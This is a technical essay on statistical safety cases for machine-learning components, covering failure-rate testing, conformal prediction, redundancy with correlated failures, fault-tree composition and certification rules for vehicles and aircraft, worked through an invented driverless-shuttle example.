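Demonstrating aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour at 95% confidence takes three billion failure-free hours, which a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to accumulate. A single failure raises the requirement to 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers then correct the fault, they must start again with the new version, because IEC allows operating experience from several sites to be combined only if the software version is identical.

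Distribution-free methods do not escape this, because a sample of 999 encounters contains almost no information about events that happen once in a million.

The objection is much weaker for moderate rates. Demonstrating a 1% miss rate per encounter takes 299 independent drives, which is expensive but possible. Engineers can therefore test a component against a rate they can feasibly demonstrate and argue for the rest by other means, such as redundancy. Ladkin and Littlewood also say that evaluators usually need to know the software's internal design. That knowledge is harder to provide for a neural network than for the programs they had in mind, so the argument will have to rely more on other safeguards in the vehicle.

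### The objection that design faults have no rate

The other objection is that a failure rate for software is meaningless. Software failures are "systematic", in that a program that fails on some input will fail on that input every time. Engineers sometimes conclude from this that chance plays no part in software failure.

The usual reply is that the program may be deterministic while its inputs arrive at random. Ladkin and Littlewood set this out for a program whose output depends only on its input. Each possible input d either gives a correct output or does not, and in operation d arrives with some probability P(d). The probability of failure on a demand is then

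p = Σ P(d), summed over the inputs on which the program is wrong.

The shuttle's detector 3.2 always outputs the same region for the same images, but the number of misses in a month is still random because nobody knows which pedestrian will step out next, or in what light.

The reply is right, but the formula also shows that p depends on the inputs as well as on the program, so the same detector has a different failure rate on a different route. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore insist that inputs in future use must have a distribution identical to that of the recorded inputs, not just a similar one. They give the example of software that stops doing its critical job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier's records would usually contain no such episodes. If that combination occurs occasionally in a new application, the software will fail there,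 however long its record of success.

The target determines how closely the distributions have to match. Suppose the shuttle meets a new kind of obstacle in one encounter out of 10,000 and always misses it. This adds 0.01 percentage points to the miss rate, which hardly matters to a claim of 1%. But it means one miss every 5,000 hours, which is 200 times the hazard target if every miss causes a collision. An argument for a very low rate needs evidence about inputs that are just as rare.

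Future inputs have to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, but they need not repeat them. Ladkin takes this requirement too far in discussing operating systems, which Annex D recommends for this kind of analysis. He treats everything an operating system receives between start-up and shutdown as a single input. Such a sequence will almost never repeat, and he infers that the numbers are valid only if exactly the recorded sequences occur again. But no two camera images are identical either, and encounters can still be random draws from one population. Drawing the shuttle's recording drives at random from its timetable is evidence that its future inputs will come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

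His other concern, about memory, does apply to the shuttle. If the software that tracks obstacles carries information from one encounter to the next, an early error can cause a later one, so the encounters are not independent trials. Ladkin and Littlewood show that software can use memory within a trial if it returns to the same initial state afterwards. The shuttle engineers could treat all the images from an encounter as one input and verify that the tracker resets between encounters.

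### A limit set by a regulator

Levy and Perl (2026) observe in *Bounding the Black Box* that neither the EU's AI Act nor the main American risk framework sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risk, while the American framework is voluntary. In April 2026 they proposed a two-stage certificate. A regulator first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of input disturbances that the system must withstand. The developer then uses a statistical tool to show that the failure probability is below the limit, and repeats the test whenever the system changes materially.

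Levy and Perl compare the first stage to a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. Setting the numerical target publicly and in advance prevents a developer from choosing it after seeing the results, and lets the people at risk contest it.

The second stage uses RoMA and its extension gRoMA. RoMA takes one input, such as an image of a pedestrian, and generates many randomly disturbed copies. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer. It then tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforms them if they do not, and uses the fitted curve to calculate how often the score would cross a failure threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of correctly classified inputs, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

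The normality assumption lets RoMA estimate probabilities too small to measure directly from its sample, but it is also the tool's main weakness. On a bell curve, a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the mean, while a thousand scores rarely reach beyond three or four. Suppose one disturbance in 100,000 makes the network fail in an entirely different way. About 99% of samples of a thousand would contain no such disturbance. The scores could then look normal and the tool could report 10⁻⁹, although the true failure rate is at least 10⁻⁵. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system.

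In two reported checks, RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact calculations on small collision-avoidance networks, and within 0.17 percentage points of the truth on a language model with random typing errors, where the scores often failed the normality test. But an error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than 10⁻⁹. The checks therefore support using RoMA for rates of a few per cent, but don't show how accurate it is at one in a billion.

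When normality fails, Levy and Perl would narrow the range of disturbances until normality holds, or test every possible input, which is rarely feasible. For the language model, they suggest disturbing the input with words of similar meaning instead of typing errors. They would record typing errors as uncertified, even though users will still make them.

Their worked example is a car's automatic emergency braking, with aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. They present it as a proof of concept and give no measured results. It has three problems, even if the scores are normal:

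- The limit is per hour, but the tool estimates a probability per disturbed image, and the example compares them without conversion. At ten images a second, a camera processes 36,000 images an hour. If one bad image could cause a failure, the limit per image would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.
- The tool samples only images that the network already classifies correctly. A detector that missed 1% of pedestrians in undisturbed images could still pass.
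- For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality needs about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. The zero-failure formula needs 4.6 × 10⁹, which is already far too many.

Aviation's numerical limit is also doubtful as a target for a car's camera. It came from dividing the accident record of aircraft among an assumed 100 failure conditions, and there is no reason the same calculation should suit a camera.

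A regulator could keep the first stage and replace the tool with an exact binomial test on independent encounters, with a target rate that testing can demonstrate. Levy and Perl name conformal prediction and other distribution-free methods as directions for further work. For the shuttle, the regulator might set a maximum miss rate of 1% per encounter on the town route, and the detector would pass if it completed 299 drives without a miss. The regulator would still need to justify choosing 1%, which depends on how often a miss leads to a collision.

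## From a component's miss rate to the probability of a system hazard

At a 1% miss rate, the shuttle misses an obstacle about every 50 hours, while its target allows one collision in a million hours. (All the shuttle's numbers are invented.) The engineers therefore have to show that at most one miss in 20,000 ends in a collision, and this depends on the tracking, planning and braking as well as on the detector.

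### Harmless misses and dangerous coverage

Many misses are harmless. The mirror of a parked van may stick out of the van's region while the shuttle's path still leaves a metre of room. If the engineers score each encounter by its worst image, they also count a miss when the detector briefly loses a pedestrian at 40 metres, although the shuttle has plenty of time to brake.

Collisions can also happen when the region covers the whole obstacle. The tracker may misestimate a cyclist's speed, so that the planner predicts she will clear the lane. The region may appear too late for the shuttle to stop, or the brakes may fail. The detector can also output a region where there is no obstacle, which doesn't count as a miss but may make the shuttle brake hard and cause a standing passenger to fall.

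Dong and colleagues divide object detection into four functions: classifying an object when it first comes into view, locating it, doing so in time, and tracking it afterwards. Their safety argument develops only classification. The shuttle's conformal regions deal with location, so a safety case that used both methods would still need separate evidence about timing and tracking.

### Choosing a loss that counts hazardous errors

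The engineers can get closer to the hazard by changing what they count. At speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration b, a vehicle needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2b)

to stop. A shuttle travelling at 5 metres per second, with a one-second reaction time and a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, needs 10 metres. The engineers could set the loss for an encounter to 1 if any part of an obstacle in the shuttle's path is still outside the region when the shuttle is 10 metres away, and to 0 otherwise. Werling and colleagues use a similar definition in an example, where a sensor fails if it does not detect a pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. For classifiers, Dong and colleagues would count only safety-related errors, such as labelling a red traffic light green but not the reverse.

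Suppose that one miss in ten is hazardous in this sense, so the true rate of hazardous misses is 0.1%. The engineers cannot claim 0.1% from the same data. If they see no hazardous miss on 299 drives, their bound at 95% confidence is still 1%, because the zero-failure formula depends only on the number of trials. A bound of 0.1% takes 2,995 drives without a hazardous miss. The narrower loss does allow smaller regions, because fewer calibration encounters count against each setting.

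The engineers might also weight errors by severity, with a loss of 1 for missing a person and 0.05 for missing a traffic cone. But if people make up a tenth of encounters, the detector could miss one person in ten and still have an expected loss of 1%, so the safety case needs a separate claim about missed people.

A loss based on stopping distance also makes the bound depend on the rest of the vehicle. If the operator raises the speed to 7 metres per second, the stopping distance grows to about 17 metres, and the engineers have to recompute every loss even though the detector has not changed.

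### What the rest of the shuttle has to achieve

Let d be the number of encounters per hour, p the miss rate and q the probability of a collision given a miss. Then

collisions per hour that begin with a miss = d × p × q.

For the shuttle, 2 × 0.01 × q must be at most 10⁻⁶, so q can be at most 5 in 100,000. This limit is too loose because it counts only collisions that begin with a miss, and the shuttle could also hit an obstacle that its region covers. If the engineers give each kind of collision half the target, q can be at most 2.5 in 100,000, and the probability of a collision when there is no miss can be at most about 2.5 in 10 million.

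It is hard to measure q because only misses provide data on it. To support an upper bound of 5 in 100,000 on q at 95% confidence, the engineers would need about 60,000 independent misses without a collision. At one miss every 50 hours, that takes three million hours, as long as it would take to test the whole shuttle directly for a rate of at most one collision in a million hours. Splitting the hazard into factors therefore saves no testing unless the engineers have another source of evidence about q.

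Testers could stage misses on a test track by switching off the detector. But staged misses happen in whatever weather the track has that day, while real ones may be caused by glare or fog that also affects the rest of the vehicle.

### Fog in both channels

Suppose the shuttle has an emergency brake with its own laser scanner, and that this second channel fails in 5 of every 100,000 encounters. The engineers multiply:

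2 × 0.01 × 0.00005 = 10⁻⁶ per hour.

This meets the target exactly, but only if the two channels fail independently. Now suppose that one encounter in 25,000 happens in fog so dense that both channels always fail. In all other encounters, the detector misses just under 1% and the brake fails once in 100,000. The overall failure rates of the two channels are the same as before, but

P(both fail) ≈ 0.00004 + 0.01 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.00004,

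which is about 8 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour, or 80 times the target. The 299 drives that support the miss rate have only about a 1% chance of including such an encounter.

The general formula for two channels with failure rates p₁ and p₂, whose failures have correlation ρ, is

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the fog example, the correlation ρ is only about 0.06. A correlation of 0.0007 would double the hazard rate, and no feasible test could distinguish that from zero. The engineers therefore have to analyse the design and the environment for possible common causes, such as fog, low sun, a dirty windscreen, a shared power supply or a single clock for both channels.

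Once they have found a common cause, they can calculate the hazard separately in each condition. If condition c makes up a share π_c of encounters and the channels fail independently within it,

P(both fail) = Σ π_c p₁,c p₂,c.

They can also reduce the share of encounters that happen in the worst condition. A visibility sensor that takes the shuttle out of service before 99% of the dense-fog encounters would bring the hazard rate back to just under one in a million per hour, as long as taking it out of service is safe.

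### Rules for combining failure probabilities

Engineers usually organise such calculations in a fault tree. An "or" gate means that any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above, and an "and" gate means that all of them must happen. The rules for the gates need different conditions:

| Situation | Rule | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Any one failure is enough | P ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k (the union bound) | None |
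| All must fail, worst case | P ≤ the smallest of the p's | None |
| All must fail | P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k | Independent failures |
| A failure at any of T time steps is enough | P ≤ Tα | Failure probability of at most α at each step |
| Several confidence bounds must all be true | Confidence ≥ 1 − (δ₁ + … + δ_k) | None, where δ is the chance that a bound is false |

The union bound also lets engineers split an error budget among components, in any shares that add up to the permitted failure probability. For the shuttle's emergency brake and detector, however, the worst-case rule can guarantee no better than 5 in 100,000 per encounter, which is 100 times the hazard target. An argument from redundancy therefore has to establish something about how the two components' failures depend on each other.

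Summing miss rates over many time steps gives a weak bound unless the rate at each step is very low. Suppose the shuttle predicts a region for a pedestrian's position at each of the next 20 steps, with a 1% miss rate per step. By the union bound, the chance that she leaves her region at some step could be as high as 20%. To keep the total at 1%, the engineers would need a miss rate of 0.05% per step, and even an average guarantee at that level requires at least 1,999 calibration trajectories.

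They can avoid this by calibrating on whole trajectories. Each trajectory gets a single score,

s = max over t of (e_t / σ_t),

where e_t is the prediction error at step t and σ_t is the typical error at that step, estimated from the training data. If q* is the conformal threshold for these scores, the region at step t has radius q*σ_t, and the pedestrian leaves at least one region exactly when s exceeds q*. Now 99 trajectories are enough for the average guarantee of 1%, and 299 for 95% confidence. The trajectories have to be exchangeable as wholes, though the steps within one may depend on each other in any way. However, pedestrians react to the shuttle, so a planner that drives differently will produce different trajectories and need a new calibration.

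If the engineers bound the failure rates of four components at 95% confidence each, the four 5% chances of error add up to 20%, so they can be only 80% confident that all four bounds hold. For 95% confidence overall, each bound needs 98.75% confidence, which raises the number of failure-free drives needed to support a 1% limit from 299 to 437. All four bounds can use the same drives, because adding the chances of error does not require the errors to be independent.

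### Dong and colleagues' reliability model

Dong and colleagues start with a hazard analysis, in which a team checks each data flow in the system against guide words such as "too late", "wrong value" and "no value". They link causes to consequences as chains of events, combine the chains into a fault tree, and use the tree to derive a limit on the classifier's error rate. For a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment, one chain runs from a misclassified object to the vehicle failing to keep a safe distance.

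To estimate the error rate, they use the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of inputs in actual use. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that all the inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate the probability Op_i that an input in use falls in cell i.
3. Sample inputs from the cell and estimate the share λ_i that the classifier gets wrong.
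4. Add up the cells, λ = Σ Op_i λ_i, and compute an upper confidence bound from the estimated variance.

Their argument templates follow the same order. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. To support it, the writer argues that the system meets all its safety requirements and uses the fault tree to divide the numerical requirements among components. The writer then argues for each of the four steps in a lower template, with the modelling assumptions as side claims.

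Most cells contain no labelled data, and in those cells the method treats the label the classifier chooses most often as correct. This assumption looks especially doubtful, because if the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the method records no errors there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong if such cells exist.

The paper's results suggest that this may matter. The sum λ is defined as the error rate on random inputs from the operational profile, so it should be close to the error on a test set from the same profile. On three artificial datasets the test errors were 1.8%, 8.0% and 0.79%, but the reported upper bounds at 97.5% confidence were 0.49%, 0.83% and 0.53%. Part of the gap seems to be an arithmetic error. The reported bounds match the mean plus 1.96 times the variance, while the paper's formula uses the standard deviation. Using the standard deviation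 gives bounds of about 0.9%, 1.6% and 0.8%, and the first two are still far below the test errors. Unless those test sets were very small or did not follow the profile, some assumption must have failed.

The method also assumes that the cell estimates are independent, which Dong and colleagues concede is hard to justify. For images there are too many cells to examine them all, so they test a random sample of small neighbourhoods around known images and assume that this sampling is the main source of uncertainty.

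Dong and colleagues also tried the method on a physical ground vehicle that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Training on deliberately disturbed images is supposed to make a detector more robust, but here it reduced mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, from about 0.99 to 0.80 on the test images. They warn that such a large loss of accuracy can make the component less reliable overall. The vehicle studies show how to carry out the steps but do not compare a hazard rate with a target. For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues suggest using the record of human divers and remote operators as the benchmark, but note that such data may be lacking.

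### Redundant sensors in BMW's framework

Werling and colleagues work down from the injury rate. For short events, such as another car cutting in, their formula is

injuries per hour = λ_s × p_b × p_c × p_i,

where λ_s is how often the scenario occurs per hour, p_b the probability that the vehicle behaves hazardously in it, p_c the probability that this causes a collision, and p_i the probability that the collision injures someone. For continuous tasks, such as following a truck, they replace the first two factors with the share of driving time spent in the scenario and the hourly rate of hazardous behaviour during it. The engineers set a limit on injuries and solve for the hazardous behaviour they can allow. The limit comes from human drivers, whom the system must beat by a chosen safety factor.

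A Bayesian network, a diagram of how some probabilities depend on others, links these factors. In its simplest form, behaviour, collision and injury depend on which scenario occurs but not on other conditions within it. Werling and colleagues warn that this simplification can be inaccurate when several probabilities depend on a common variable. They recommend conservative estimates, narrower scenarios or a more detailed network. The framework also includes a separate analysis of dependent performance.

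Their example of redundancy shows how much this matters. A car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (camera, LiDAR and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. The example uses Bayesian estimates of (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2), or 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two fail is

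p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Testing the whole system as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so the calculation appears to cut the data needed by a factor of 100. In what they call a first analysis, Werling and colleagues assume independence because the sensors use different physical principles.

The lower failure probability depends entirely on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Each system failure involves at least two sensor failures, so without independence the probability could be as high as (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)/2, or 0.3%, about 270 times the estimate under independence. For a less extreme case, suppose that heavy spray blinds two of the sensors in one encounter out of 10,000. The system then fails at least nine times as often as estimated under independence, and 1,000 encounters have only about a 10% chance of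 including the spray. Redundancy is still worth having, but the evidence for its benefit has to include tests in conditions that could affect several sensors at once.

### Layers around a language-model agent

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong et al., May 2026) applies composition rules to agents in which a language model makes plans and carries them out with software tools or a robot. Its example is a robot that visits residents in a care home. A user layer checks the robot's plan against the instructions and policies, an operational layer checks that the surroundings are within the operational domain, and a functional layer prevents collisions as the robot moves. The architecture is called "assume-guarantee" because each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption.

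The robot is safe only if all three layers do their job. If they succeed with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F, the worst case is

P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2.

This is the union bound stated in terms of success. With the paper's illustrative values of 95%, 90% and 92%, the layers' failure probabilities add up to 23%, so the guaranteed probability of success is at least 77%. A 99% guarantee from this bound would require the failure probabilities to add up to no more than 1%.

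The chain rule can give a higher figure:

P(safe) = p_U × P(O succeeds | U succeeded) × P(F succeeds | U and O succeeded).

The chain rule is exact and does not require the layers to be independent. With assumed conditional probabilities of 94% and 96%, it gives 85.7%. But the engineers must then estimate how well each layer performs on the plans that the earlier layers approved.

The paper's other calculations are less reliable. One formula adds the probabilities that pairs of layers fail together but leaves out the probability that all three do. The paper presents the result, 83.0%, as a lower bound, but the exact formula gives 82.6% with the same inputs and a small probability of triple failure. Using the largest triple-failure probability that the pairwise figures permit gives a valid lower bound of 81%. The chain rule's 85.7% is also supposed to be exact, so its inputs must describe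 a different robot from the inputs that give 82.6%.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that if one language model underlies several layers, their correlated failures make the bounds too cautious but still valid. This is true of the worst-case bound because any layer's failure counts as a system failure, so fewer plans fail in total when the layers' failures overlap. The argument does not apply to backups such as the shuttle's emergency brake, where the system fails only when both channels fail, so overlap makes system failure more likely.

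None of these formulas gives the layers' probabilities. Each step of an agent's log depends on earlier steps, so the steps are not independent trials. Bensalem and colleagues say that no existing method handles this dependence together with different kinds of layers and a shared model. They describe their bounds as a target for certification, not as certificates ready for use. Changing the model would also require new estimates.

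### Abstaining moves the risk

A component can meet almost any limit on its errors by answering less often. Bensalem and colleagues admit that an extremely cautious layer could block every action and still satisfy its safety guarantee.

What happens next determines whether this is safe. In Patel and Jung's LiDAR experiment, strict thresholds rejected most of the correct detections, and each rejected detection of a real car is a car that the planner may not know about. The shuttle could instead treat uncertainty as a reason to stop. If it abstains in a share a of encounters and its fallback leads to a collision with probability f each time, then, counting only these two routes to a collision,

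collisions per encounter = (1 − a) × p × q + a × f,

where p is now the miss rate among the encounters in which it does not abstain.

Suppose that abstaining in 30% of encounters reduces p from 1% to 0.1%. The hazard target allows 5 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per encounter, and the engineers give half of this to each term. The rest of the system may then fail in about 36 of 100,000 misses instead of 5, but the fallback may fail in only about 8 of 10 million uses. Abstention lowers the detector's miss rate but requires a very reliable fallback, so the safety case needs evidence for f as well as for p.

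The engineers also have to compute p over only the encounters where the detector doesn't abstain. If the miss rate over all encounters is 1%, the rate among these could be as high as 1%/(1 − a), or about 1.4% here, because all the misses may occur when the detector is confident.

Stopping has its own hazards. BMW's system has a driver, and in Werling and colleagues' example, a traffic-jam system asks the driver to take over in rain or before roadworks and makes a controlled stop in its lane if the driver does not respond. A driverless shuttle might stop and call a remote operator. While it waits, another vehicle could hit it from behind, or it could block an ambulance. Fog could also make every shuttle in the fleet call at once, so a fallback that works for one shuttle on a clear day may fail for lack of a free operator when it is most needed.

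## Meeting automotive, aviation and rail requirements

The shuttle engineers have to defend their argument to an assessor, who will check it against the standards for road vehicles. If they put the same detector in an aircraft or a train, the assessor would expect different documentation, and the miss rate would have a different role in it. The standards in all three sectors mostly require evidence of performance and leave the choice of statistical method to the applicant.

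### Road vehicles

ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, sets its targets for the whole vehicle. Patel and Jung report that it defines an acceptance criterion as representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, and a validation target as a value that engineers use to argue that the vehicle meets the criterion. The standard also mentions performance targets for single elements but does not define them.

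The shuttle's acceptance criterion is a collision rate below one per million hours. A possible validation target is three million hours of driving without a collision, which would support that rate with 95% confidence. The 1% miss rate is a performance target for one element, and the argument from misses to collisions connects it to the acceptance criterion.

ISO 21448 also requires them to evaluate how the shuttle responds to triggering conditions, which are specific conditions in a scenario that set off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. Dusk could be one for the shuttle, because the detector misses far more obstacles then. A single miss rate for the whole service is therefore not enough. The standard's own example of a statistical argument gives little help here, since it assumes one environment and doesn't cover others. The engineers would have to list the suspected conditions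 and provide a separate bound for each, based on its own independent drives.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, requires developers to identify any AI component that meets its safety requirements for only part of its possible inputs, and to report this limitation to the developers of the larger system. If the dry-weather threshold fails in rain, for example, the detector team has to tell the team that designs the shuttle. Both teams therefore need to know which population the claim covers, and a supplier who reports only "99% coverage" leaves this out.

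UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but sets no failure rate that every product must achieve. The developer chooses the claims and has to defend them, so the bound would be included as an evidence node, with its assumptions as sub-claims. A method such as AMLAS could supply the part of the argument about the detector.

### Aviation guidance and rule-making

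Aviation assigns each function a design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. For ordinary software, the more demanding levels require engineers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. Authorities therefore need other evidence, some of it statistical.

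The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first guidance in 2021 as a "concept paper". EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) gave it practical force by requiring applicants with machine learning in small aircraft to show compliance with each applicable objective in the paper. Several objectives in EASA's guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise them, correspond to sub-claims in the shuttle's argument:

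| EASA objective | What the applicant has to show | Matching part of the shuttle's argument |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | The data are complete, accurate and correctly labelled | Representative data and correct labels |
| LM-02, LM-05 | The model meets suitable performance measures on independent data sets that reflect operating conditions | No leaks, and part of exchangeability |
| LM-04 | Quantifiable bounds limit how much worse the model may do on new data | The bound itself |
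| LM-06 | Moving the model from the training computer to the aircraft does not degrade it | The installed model is the calibrated one |

As with AMLAS, no objective in this summary asks how many independent units, such as flights, the data come from.

EASA will initially accept only models that learn from labelled examples and whose training ends before installation, and it will accept none at levels A or B. Excluding those levels means that applicants do not have to demonstrate a rate of at most one failure per billion hours. Level C is still demanding, because the failure conditions it covers may normally occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours. Supporting that rate for a whole function by testing alone would take about 300,000 failure-free hours.

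The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case and writes an "issue paper" for each new kind of technology. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the trained model and then show that the installed system meets them. Two of the six are the expected error on new inputs and a quantitative level of confidence. An error bound such as "at most 1% with 95% confidence" would fit these two more directly than any European objective except LM-04.

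EASA has not finished its rules for AI in aviation. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to each area of aviation, but a summary that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September mentions only the first. In June the agency also released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present. It took comments on that issue until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

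The joint standard that both authorities are waiting for, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America, is late. In August 2025 its committee was working through about 1,800 comments on a draft and aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, due on 31 December. The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, up to level C. The FAA is also concerned that the draft focuses too much on how developers build the model and too little on evaluating the finished one. Statistical bounds are evidence about the finished model, so they may be more useful to applicants in America.

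### Two kinds of generalisation bound

EASA's guidance rests on "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to the data and the training. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* traces the framework to a joint study by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company. That study also discusses generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to train it. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, give the general form:

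P(|r − r̂| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here r is the true error rate and r̂ is the error rate on the training set. The margin ε depends on the model's complexity, the number of training examples and δ.

A simple version makes the role of complexity clear. Suppose training selects one model from a fixed list of N, using n independent examples. Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap for any one model, and the union bound extends the limit to the whole list. With probability at least 1 − δ,

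r ≤ r̂ + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

Real vision networks have millions of weights, but even a network with 10,000 weights of 8 bits each has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln N is about 55,000. To reduce the margin to one percentage point at 95% confidence, the engineers would need about 280 million independent training images.

If developers freeze the network and then test it on images not used in training, N is 1 and about 15,000 images are enough for the same margin. If the network makes no errors on the test images, 299 are again enough for a 1% limit on the error rate.

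PAC-Bayesian bounds, which are based on training data, are tighter. They replace ln N with a measure of how far training has moved a probability distribution over models from its starting point. But they apply to a weighted vote of many models, whereas the aircraft may carry only one of them.

For objective LM-04, a bound from held-out data therefore looks like the better choice for a large network. It is also a generalisation bound, for a set of candidate models that contains only one. An applicant would still have to persuade EASA of this, because the agency has not settled how applicants should meet the objective. It funded a research project partly to find out, and EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* notes that practicable means of compliance need further research in several areas of the guidance.

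### Finding the whole runway

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol et al., 2025) applies conformal prediction to a camera-based landing system. The study has authors from Airbus and the French railway company SNCF. In the system, a detector draws a box around the runway, and the image is cropped to that box. A second model finds the runway's corners in the crop, and the last stage calculates the aircraft's position from them. If the box cuts off corners, the position becomes unreliable.

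The usual accuracy score, mean average precision (mAP), does not sufficiently penalise a predicted box that leaves out part of the runway. It counts the box as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. Two detectors that use YOLO, a common design, scored 97% and 98% on the test images. Zouzou and colleagues then introduced conformal mean average precision (C-mAP), which also requires the box to contain the whole runway, and the same detectors scored 0.8% and 1.3%.

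The researchers widened the boxes by a margin based on how far each of the four sides fell short of the true box on calibration images. They set the total miss rate at 30% and allowed each side a quarter of it, or 7.5%, so by the union bound at least 70% of boxes should contain the runway. The observed share was 74–77% across the two detectors and two ways of adding the margin. The sides of the boxes grew by 11–16% on average. C-mAP rose to 53–57%, while ordinary mAP stayed at 93% or more.

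C-mAP is well below coverage here, mostly because of how average precision is calculated. Average precision is the area under a curve of precision against recall, where precision is the share of boxes that count as correct and recall is the share of runways found. Each image has one runway and roughly one box. If a share c of the boxes is correct at every confidence level, precision stays near c until recall reaches c, where the curve ends, so the area is about c². Coverage of 74–77% gives 55–59%, about two points above the reported scores. C-mAP therefore adds little to the coverage figure here, and a reviewer should also ask for coverage, which is much easier to interpret.

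The study could support this claim:

> Averaged over calibration sets, the widened box contains the whole runway in at least 70% of images like those in the test set.

A landing system would need far more than 70%. If a 1% limit is divided equally among four sides, each side gets 0.25%, and the average guarantee needs at least 399 calibration images. Using a single score instead, such as the largest of the four errors, would lower that minimum to 99 images.

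Several sub-claims still need evidence. All the training images were synthetic, and the test set's mix of real and synthetic images does not match what an aircraft will meet in service. The paper counts each image as a separate sample, although images of the same runway or the same approach resemble one another. It used "the remaining 20% of the test set", about 460 images, for the conformal experiments but does not explain how it divided them between calibration and testing. The margins come from boxes already paired with a runway, so the safety case needs separate evidence that the detector finds the runway at all.

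### Warning a test pilot

Test pilots fly manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour engineers know only roughly. Feldman, Harp and colleagues built a monitor to warn the pilot a quarter of a second before the aircraft becomes unsafe (*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, 2025). They tested it only in simulation, on a single manoeuvre in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each. They counted a flight as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached half that of gravity.

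They drew the aircraft's parameters at random and simulated flights until they had 50 unsafe ones. One model predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead. The monitor then compares the prediction with earlier examples and warns if it is close enough to the unsafe ones. As with the driver alerts, conformal prediction sets the cut-off to keep the chance of a missed warning to at most a chosen ε. With 50 unsafe flights, ε cannot usefully go below about 2%, the same limit as for the shuttle's 50 drives.

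Feldman and colleagues repeated this with ten data sets and tested on 500 flights. Their monitor's average rate of missed warnings stayed below the bound. It gave fewer false alarms than most alternatives, but not fewer than a simple rule that predicted the sideways acceleration and compared it with the limit. That rule had the advantage of using the definition of "unsafe" directly, which may be impossible when safety depends on a slow structural analysis.

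Simulation solves the shuttle engineers' problem with independence, because each simulated flight is a separate random draw. Engineers can also run as many simulated flights as they like. But the claim holds for the real aircraft only if the aircraft's parameters are a random draw from the simulator's distribution, and the study has no flight data to support this.

The guarantee is also an average over aircraft. In the study's model, the parameters fully determine how the manoeuvre goes. So if the monitor misses the danger for one aircraft, it will miss it every time the pilot repeats that manoeuvre, and a 2% bound doesn't protect that pilot. The safety case would also have to show that a quarter of a second is long enough for a person to notice the warning and abort, which seems doubtful.

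### Two networks that read runway signs

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, relied instead on redundancy and development rigour. Their system reads airport signs from a camera and could warn the crew, or brake, if the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission. That function requires level C. They ran two different networks in parallel, each needing only level D, and added a monitor that blocks the output when the two disagree.

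To make the networks different, they had different people build them in different programming languages and trained them on images from two flight simulators. By their own analysis, the design met 14 of 23 additional objectives for level C directly, and four more through tests on the networks instead of the final code. They used the redundancy to justify the other five, such as tracing the design back to requirements.

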